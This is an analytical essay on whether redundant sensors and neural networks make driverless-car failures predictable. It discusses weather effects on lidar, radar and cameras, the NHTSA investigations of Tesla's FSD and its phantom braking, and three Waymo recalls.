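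Weather can have a similar effect without disabling anything. Suppose that heavy snow accounts for 1% of cases and half of each channel's misses. Each channel misses one obstacle in 200 during snow. Even if the two channels' misses are independent while it snows, both miss the same obstacle in one in four million cases (0.01 × 1/200 × 1/200). This is 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying the channels' overall miss rates.

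If two sensing systems fail independently, the probability that both fail at once is the product of their separate failure probabilities. Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems, has built its driverless technology around this principle. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. The finished car combines both systems, each of which builds its own complete model of the surroundings. If one system fails, the other is supposed to keep driving.

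In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), who worked for Mobileye and its parent company, Intel, calculates that if each of two sensor channels fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by his own figure of one injury crash per 50,000 hours of human driving, it is 2,000 times safer.

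The calculation also treats each hour as a separate case, which ignores how long a failure lasts. If each failure lasts one hour, two independent channels will be down at the same time about once in 50 million hours. If each lasts ten hours, as when mud stays on a sensor, that becomes about once in five million hours.

Weast mainly argues that it is infeasible to prove a rate of one failure in ten million hours by driving, because that would take 30 billion miles at 30 mph. But ten million hours at 30 mph is 300 million miles, and Waymo had already driven nearly 200 million without a driver by February 2026. Weast's better point is that, in principle, each new version of the software restarts the count. Testing each channel separately needs far less driving, tens of thousands of hours by Mobileye's estimate.

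That much driving is enough to test each channel, but not to test whether the channels are independent. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of failures share a cause, engineers would have to examine about 300 failures and find no shared causes. At one failure in 10,000 hours, collecting 300 takes three million hours. Mobileye claims only that separating the sensor types increases independence, which is reasonable, but then multiplies the two probabilities as if the channels were fully independent.

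### Which weather breaks independence?

Zendel and colleagues checked how often a camera and a lidar suffer together. They used a public dataset from Audi, recorded in daylight. Software picked out frames in which the camera image was degraded, and the researchers then inspected the lidar data for the same moment. Leaving out the software's false alarms, their counts give these shares:

| Problem in the camera image | Frames | Lidar also degraded | Lidar strongly degraded |
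| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too bright | 2,690 | 8% | 0.1% |
| Spray, fog and other particles | 623 | 68% | 29% |
| Too dark | 94 | 55% | 15% |

Bright light hardly affected the lidar, but spray and fog often degraded both sensors. Most of the "too dark" frames show dark moving cars, and the researchers found it hard to judge the quality of the lidar's data on those cars. The percentages measure degraded data rather than missed obstacles, so they can't replace the 1% in the calculation. Neighbouring frames also tend to show the same scene.

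In Mobileye's design, fog therefore weakens the whole camera channel and the lidar in the other channel. The radar still works well in fog but has trouble identifying stopped vehicles. If it can't measure height and direction finely, the channels are least independent in the case followed here, a stationary lorry in fog. Heavy rain is worse in that it degraded the radar at Cardington as well as the camera and lidar. Slush can cover every sensor on the front of a car. Darkness and low sun mainly affect the camera, so the separation should work as intended in those conditions.

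Possenti and colleagues identify further gaps unrelated to weather. A knock can shift a sensor so that it reports objects in the wrong place while showing no sign of a fault. Delayed data can also make the combined picture wrong before any comparison takes place.

### Noticing the fog and responding to it

Combining sensors can hide a failure without revealing which sensor is at fault, so the car also needs to detect when a sensor is degraded. Possenti and colleagues suggest matching the check to the cause. Comparing sensors can reveal one that has shifted, timestamps can reveal old data, and measures of each sensor's own signal can reveal the effects of weather and wear.

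In the best-documented recent example, from October 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues' ground robot switched from lidar to radar in smoke-filled tunnels. In one tunnel, it switched after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar data stopped altogether. The lidar-based position estimate then drifted. Its root-mean-square difference from the estimate the robot chose, an average that gives large differences extra weight, was 18 kilometres, compared with about 1.1 metres for the radar-based estimate. In two runs through clear air, the robot never switched unnecessarily.

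The researchers had no independent record of where the robot was, so these figures measure only agreement, and a radar error would have gone unnoticed. The timing depended heavily on which signs the software monitored. When it didn't monitor the number and density of the lidar points, it switched only after 125 seconds, five seconds before the data stopped. When it didn't monitor the signs related to movement, it switched slightly earlier than the full version, so monitoring more signs was not always better. The study also didn't test detecting a lorry, which is a different task from finding one's position in a tunnel.

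A car that detects fog can slow down. The table applies the derived safety requirement from the HAZOP entry to dark obstacles, using the lidar ranges calculated earlier. The calculations assume a 0.2-second delay, then braking at 1 g on a dry road or 5 m/s² on a wet one.

| Visibility | Lidar range, dark surface | Highest safe speed, dry road | Highest safe speed, wet road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
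| Clear air | 50 m | 66 mph (106 km/h) | 48 mph (77 km/h) |
| 500 m | 39 m | 58 mph (93 km/h) | 42 mph (68 km/h) |
| 165 m | 29 m | 49 mph (79 km/h) | 36 mph (58 km/h) |
| 100 m | 24 m | 44 mph (71 km/h) | 32 mph (52 km/h) |
| 50 m | 17 m | 37 mph (59 km/h) | 27 mph (43 km/h) |

A car with only this older lidar would have to slow to 32 mph on a wet motorway when people can see 100 metres ahead, and the traffic behind might be going much faster. Relying more on radar would allow a higher speed, but only to the extent that the radar reliably detects stopped vehicles. The car could pull over if there is a safe place to do so, but stopping in its lane would endanger traffic approaching in the fog.

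The car can also block automated driving from starting. UN Regulation 157, which governs Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, requires manufacturers to detect and compensate for weather that shortens the detection range, for example by preventing activation, handing control back to the driver or reducing speed. A system limited to 60 km/h (37 mph) must be able to detect at least 46 metres ahead. By the earlier calculation, the older lidar's range for pale surfaces would fall below this once visibility dropped to about 145 metres.

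Under the regulation, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to take back control before the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows to a stop by itself. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds, so the system may have to drive that far in fog that it has just classified as too thick.

Mercedes-Benz avoided much of this problem with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, by launching it in the United States for use only in daylight and clear weather, at up to 40 mph. A moisture sensor in a wheel housing detects wet roads.

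Waymo's driverless taxis can't hand control to a passenger, and a service that ran only in clear weather would be little use in San Francisco. The first commercial permit that California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Waymo, in 2021, covered rain and light fog. In April 2023, several Waymo cars encountered dense fog in the city, stopped on a residential street and blocked traffic.

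## Do cameras and neural networks fail less predictably than lidar and radar?

Engineers can plan for fog because they know beforehand how it affects a lidar. Critics of camera-based driving doubt that anyone knows as much about how a car that relies on cameras and a neural network will fail.

They argue first that a lidar doesn't have to recognise an object to measure its distance. It times an echo, so it measures the distance to a lorry and to a fallen mattress in the same way. Camera software has to calculate the distance from the image. An object of width W at distance Z appears w = fW/Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. The software can therefore calculate the distance, Z = fW/w, only if it knows the object's width. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide appears 36 pixels wide at 100 metres. A microcar 1.4 metres wide appears 28 pixels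 wide at the same distance, and software that mistakes it for an ordinary car will calculate that it is 129 metres away.

Modern networks also use other clues, such as where the wheels meet the road and how the picture changes as the car moves, and their errors are usually much smaller than this. But a network learns from examples how to combine those clues, so engineers have no written method to check for when it will go wrong.

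Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023) that the ways driving networks fail are "extremely hard to predict". In her account, a driving network makes statistical guesses from its training examples, much as a language model does, and training cannot cover every situation. One of her examples is a car whose behaviour on a given road changes with the time of day, possibly because of the sun's angle. Another is phantom braking, which she says nobody had anticipated and whose cause she calls a mystery.

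Neither example fits her conclusion very well. Software can calculate the sun's angle for any road at any time. Radar engineers had long anticipated false braking, which is why Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed. Braking for a shadow is different because a shadow returns no radar echo.

In her most telling case, a driverless car with all three sensors hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The car belonged to Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. Its lidar had detected the bus correctly, but a faulty software model used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the rear would be, and rejected the lidar data.

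The claim makes two comparisons, one between sensors and one between kinds of software, and one can be true without the other. In the mid-1990s the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns built cars that steered by camera with hand-designed algorithms, and an engineer could describe some of their camera failures in a sentence. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, describes how candid Dickmanns was about these limits. The cameras recorded only black and white, so they could not distinguish yellow lines from the white ones beneath them in construction zones. They also needed several frames to judge the distance of a car that cut in.

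| | Hand-written rules | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Dickmanns's cars | Tesla's current system |
| Lidar or radar | Ford's speed limit for stationary vehicles; Depth Clustering | The free-space network of Brühl and colleagues |

Ford's rule and Tesla's network differ in both sensor and software, so comparing them can't show which made the difference.

### Glare, darkness and fog

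In daylight fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls by the factor exp(−aR), with the same coefficient a as for lidar. The exponent is −aR rather than −2aR as for lidar, because the light travels only from the object to the lens. At a visibility of 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast, while a lidar receives about 5% of the echo it would receive in clear air. These percentages measure different things, but the camera's loss isn't obviously worse than the lidar's, and engineers can calculate it as easily. At night the camera loses the advantage of the one-way trip, because light from the headlights has to travel to the object and back, and the fog scatters some of it into the lens.

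Darkness is even easier to foresee. Miller points out that headlights help most with reflective things such as signs and lane lines, and much less with debris or a pedestrian in dark clothes. Dust has been a known problem since at least 2005, when Stanford's car Stanley won a desert race for driverless vehicles. Its radar could still detect metal obstacles when dust obscured the camera and the laser scanners.

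Other camera failures depend on what is in the picture. In May 2016 and March 2019, Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white tractor-trailers crossing highways in Florida, and both crashes were fatal. Miller attributes them to vision systems that failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. Both cars also had radar, which Tesla began to remove only in 2021. A truck crossing at right angles has no speed of its own towards the car, so its Doppler shift matches that of the scenery. The crashes are evidence against that combination of camera and radar, and can't show what either would have done alone. Knowing about a failure mode may also do little to prevent it, since the second crash came nearly three years after the first.

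### Why Tesla gave up radar

At a Tesla event in 2019, Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, argued that people drive with their eyes and that road builders design signs and traffic lights for eyes. Tesla also had far more data than its rivals. According to Miller, its cars had recorded over a billion miles with Autopilot by 2019, compared with about 10 million miles of automated driving at Waymo. Karpathy thought a network trained on enough strange events would learn to cope with them. If he is right, failures will become rarer, but the remaining ones may not be any easier to predict.

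Musk made a more specific argument against radar in messages that Fred Lambert published and quotes again in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*. He wrote that "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise." When the radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to rely on one of them, and conventional radar is often wrong about stationary objects.

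Suppose a car combines the hypothetical radar from earlier, which raises 100 false alarms for every real stopped car, with a camera that misses one stopped car in 1,000 in clear weather. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, then for every 1,000 stopped cars, the radar prevents one miss and causes 100,000 false brakings. In principle, an extra sensor can't hurt software that weighs it correctly, because the software could always give it no weight. But finding the right weights takes work, and in clear weather that work gains almost nothing.

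If the camera misses half of the stopped cars in fog, the same radar prevents 500 misses for the same 100,000 false brakings. That is 200 false brakings for each miss prevented, instead of 100,000, which is still too many, but a radar with better resolution would cause far fewer. Musk conceded in the messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision," but said that no such radar existed. Lambert replied at the time that it did, and he now describes it as widespread. Lambert also reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing radar, because rain or sun could blind the cameras.

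### What the degradation detection missed

A car without radar has to detect when its cameras are not working well. When Tesla began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to existing and new cars as a software update.

NHTSA has been investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced partial automation, since 17 October 2024. It opened the investigation after four crashes in which FSD was on in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. The agency described the alleged defect broadly in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), as a failure to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility. It also suspected that drivers did not know they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions for the system.

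On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one and one that caused an injury. Investigators were to examine six more recent incidents. The alleged defect is now limited to the degradation detection system's failure to detect impaired cameras and properly warn the driver.

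In the crashes that investigators had reviewed, Tesla's FSD either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla began working on an improved version of the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

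Glare, fog and dust are well-known camera weaknesses, so these failures are foreseeable. Tesla's cars seem to have fallen short on one of the four questions from the first section, whether the system recognises the condition in time. How often they do so is unclear, because NHTSA thinks that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has also published no comparable count for cars with radar or lidar, and an engineering analysis is not a finding that a defect exists.

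### "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The fourth concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over earlier in the investigation. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system in conditions like those of the nine crashes. It asked for the emails, test records and technical reports behind the document.

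The document's contents are not public. Lambert argues that it almost certainly contains Tesla's evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. He may be right, but the title alone is weak evidence. The document could describe a few test cases, or a radar that Tesla considered and rejected.

Other requests from NHTSA bear more directly on predictability. It asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for a list of the conditions the system cannot recognise. If Tesla has those figures, its engineers can predict the cameras' range in each condition, as they could for an old lidar from the table of lidar ranges. If it doesn't, the failures are unpredictable partly because nobody has measured them.

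The agency also asked why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A driver looking at a phone can hear a chime but will probably miss a yellow message. The agency asked whether updates since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility had led to more missed detections.

Tesla's publicity may have given drivers the wrong idea of what its system can do. NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked whether each one implied more capability than the system has. One of Tesla's posts reads "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. The Model Y manual, however, warns about bad weather. A driver who believed the posts would see no reason to take over, even with fog visible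 ahead.

Tesla has announced a remedy for glare, which it calls direct photon counting. Musk has said that the network receives the camera chip's raw readings instead of a processed picture. In April 2025 Tesla said that this eliminated the degradation from glare. It may well help where processing would wash out details that the chip had recorded. It can do much less about fog and dust, which block much of the light from an object before it reaches the camera. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had the update.

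The answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". This appears to be the latest document NHTSA has published in the case, so as of early December 2026 the public record contains neither the requested material nor a conclusion. Much of the material may stay secret. A year earlier, Tesla asked for confidential treatment of an entire reply, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists.

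### Braking for shadows

NHTSA's other long investigation of Tesla's sensing began in February 2022, after complaints that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars slowed down for no reason while cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on. The agency closed the case without a recall on 29 June 2026. By then, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counted about 25,900 reports, most of them from Tesla's own records, for some 695,000 cars.

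Drivers typically described the car braking on a fast road with nothing ahead, losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop or leave their lanes.

The agency gave several reasons for closing the case. It had identified no collisions, and the gap between the cars and the traffic behind had not shrunk enough to cause one. Reports had also fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. NHTSA considered the demonstrated hazard low, but said it was not ruling out a defect by closing the case.

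If a Tesla brakes suddenly and the driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by the speed lost times 1.5 seconds, which is about 7 metres for a loss of 10 mph and 13 metres for 20 mph. A driver following one second behind at 30 metres per second has a 30-metre gap, which is enough room in either case. A driver tailgating at 12 metres might hit the Tesla if it lost 20 mph, so the absence of collisions is partly due to other drivers keeping their distance and to Tesla drivers pressing the accelerator.

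The drop in reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Complaints had risen around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so their number reflects publicity as well as braking. Owners may also have got used to the braking, or stopped reporting it to an agency that had kept the case open for four years.

The most interesting finding for predictability is that some of Tesla's data came after its mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Musk had expected that removing radar would reduce conflicting signals, but the change appears to have replaced one source of false alarms with another, at least for a while. NHTSA did not establish a cause, but shadows on sunny days are a fairly specific condition, and less of Cummings's "mystery" remained in 2026 than in 2023. Drivers can't do much with this knowledge, because sunshine with shadows is so common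 (it has a high f in the earlier formula) that a driver who took over every time would hardly use the system.

### When a neural network reads the lidar

A lidar produces points, and in most current driverless cars a neural network identifies which of them belong to a car or a pedestrian. If the network was trained in clear weather, fog makes the points differ from its training data. The number of points on a car normally falls with the square of its distance. If fog removes two thirds of the points from a car 50 metres away, the car has as few points as one 87 metres away in clear air, but its measured distance is still 50 metres. That combination hardly ever occurs in the training data.

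The *Robo3D* benchmark (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests how well neural networks read degraded lidar data. The researchers added eight kinds of degradation to clear-weather recordings, including fog, snow, wet ground, missing beams and interference between sensors, each at three levels of severity. Networks that did well on the clean recordings were vulnerable to the degraded ones. To make networks more robust, the researchers trained them to depend less on the density of the lidar points.

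*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared 24 learned detectors on 27 kinds of disturbance, a test that comes close to separating the effect of the sensor from that of the software. Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to disturbed images, while those that combined lidar with cameras held up better. This is some of the best evidence that the sensor itself matters. But the experimenters chose how severe each disturbance was, and there is no natural way to match a level of image noise with a level of missing lidar points.

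Both benchmarks are three years old, and newer networks are probably more robust. Hahner and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that training on simulated fog improves detection in real fog, which works because engineers can use physics to predict what foggy data will look like. But the problem remains. The statistical test for lidar detectors described earlier dates from 2026, as does *FogDrive*, whose networks still detected vehicles better in simulated fog when they also used radar.

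A learned detector can fail at a predictable rate in fog, provided someone has measured it there, even if its individual errors are unpredictable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds 95% of cars at a visibility of 165 metres, 85% at 100 metres and 60% at 50 metres. An engineer can use those figures to set a speed limit for each visibility, although nobody can say which 15 cars in 100 the detector will miss at 100 metres. The detection rates are enough for the formula in the second section, because the driver or the software responds to the visibility rather than to individual cars.

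A learned detector can miss an object even when the sensor is working perfectly and no physical condition predicts the error. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu, Ren and colleagues designed an object that, when placed on a car's roof, hid the whole car from learned lidar detectors in 80% of cases. The lidar still received echoes from the car's body, in clear air, and no range calculation would have predicted the miss. The researchers had searched for a shape with this effect, and an ordinary roof box is unlikely to have it by accident.

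### Three Waymo recalls

Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and cameras, so their collisions with plainly visible objects are a useful check on where such errors arise.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its software had mispredicted how the towed vehicle would move, and it recalled 444 cars for an update. The failure was repeatable, since two cars with the same software made the same mistake in the same situation. Nobody had foreseen it, although anyone who knew of the first collision could have predicted the second.

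In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a telephone pole in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo's account implies that the sensors worked properly. The company traced the crash to its software, which had given the pole too low a "damage score", a number based on how much harm a collision with an object would do. It also found that its map lacked the hard edge of the roadway, and it updated the software and the map on 672 cars.

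The third recall is harder to interpret. *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*, from CBS News, reports that NHTSA had opened an investigation citing 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar objects, beginning in December 2022. In its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Waymo disclosed nine more between February and December 2024. Waymo had already identified such barriers as a weakness and was working on updates when the investigation began. A software release on 7 November 2024 made these collisions significantly less likely, and all the cars had it by 26 December. The formal recall of 1,212 cars followed in May 2025.

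Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update* quotes Waymo as attributing the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" (perception) or to how the system responded (planning). NHTSA (2025) lists the faulty component as self-driving software. Waymo changed no sensors, so they must have been providing enough information for better software to avoid most of these barriers.

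Even so, a chain is hard for a lidar to detect. The older 64-beam scanner in the Depth Clustering study has beams about 11 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres, so a chain 3 centimetres thick could hang between two of them. At 5 metres the beams are less than 3 centimetres apart, and at least one will hit the chain. Waymo's lidars are different, but any lidar gets only a few points from a distant chain, and software that discards stray points as noise or snow may discard those too. So the cause may be partly physical, even though the fix is a software update.

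All three recalls count against the idea that lidar makes a car's failures predictable. They don't show that neural networks caused the failures, since Waymo did not say which of the faulty parts were learned. An engineer could have set the pole's damage score by hand. The Cruise crash doesn't show this either, because a hand-written rule that treats every bus as rigid would fail in the same way.

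### Finding the cause of an error

Waymo could trace a collision to a single score because its software computed that score explicitly. In a modular system, perception software produces a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and separate planning software determines how the car responds. After a crash, engineers can correct the recorded list, rerun the planner and see whether the car would have braked. If it would have, the fault was in perception; otherwise, it was in planning.

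An end-to-end network has no such dividing line. A single network, trained as a whole, turns camera images into a path or steering and braking commands. Tesla moved FSD's city driving to this design in 2024 with version 12, which Tesla says replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. If such a car hits a lorry in low sun, engineers can edit the glare out of the recorded video and run the network again. If the network now brakes, glare contributed to that crash, but the test doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the lorry or detected it and judged the path to be clear.

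Some designs lie in between. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains perception, prediction and planning together but keeps the intermediate results, such as detected objects and their expected paths. Engineers can inspect these results after a crash, but they can't be sure that the planner relied on them, because it may also use information that the results don't include.

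Modular systems can also have faults that engineers miss when they test each module separately. In the Uber crash described earlier, the sensors detected Elaine Herzberg and the planner acted on what it received, but the system kept losing the record of her movement between the two. The fault lay largely in what one part passed to the other.

A program of 300,000 lines is also not a rule that a person can state. Ford's limit is predictable because it is a single condition that overrides everything else in the cruise control. A large hand-written program has thousands of conditions that affect one another, and its programmers regularly have to run it to find out what it does. In a fair comparison, between a network and a program of similar ability, hand-written code has a smaller advantage than Ford's example suggests. Its main advantage is that programmers can find the faulty line after a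 failure.

That advantage matters most when engineers repair the fault. They can raise the damage score of poles and check the change against every recorded scene with a pole in it. Retraining an end-to-end network on more examples of glare, however, may slightly alter its behaviour everywhere, including places where drivers had learned to trust it. Software engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. In its July letter, NHTSA noted that Tesla often uses "regressions" as a metric in its internal documents and asked what Tesla means by the word. If Tesla uses it in the usual sense and counts regressions separately for fog, glare and dust, it already has much of what it needs to warn drivers when an update changes where FSD fails.
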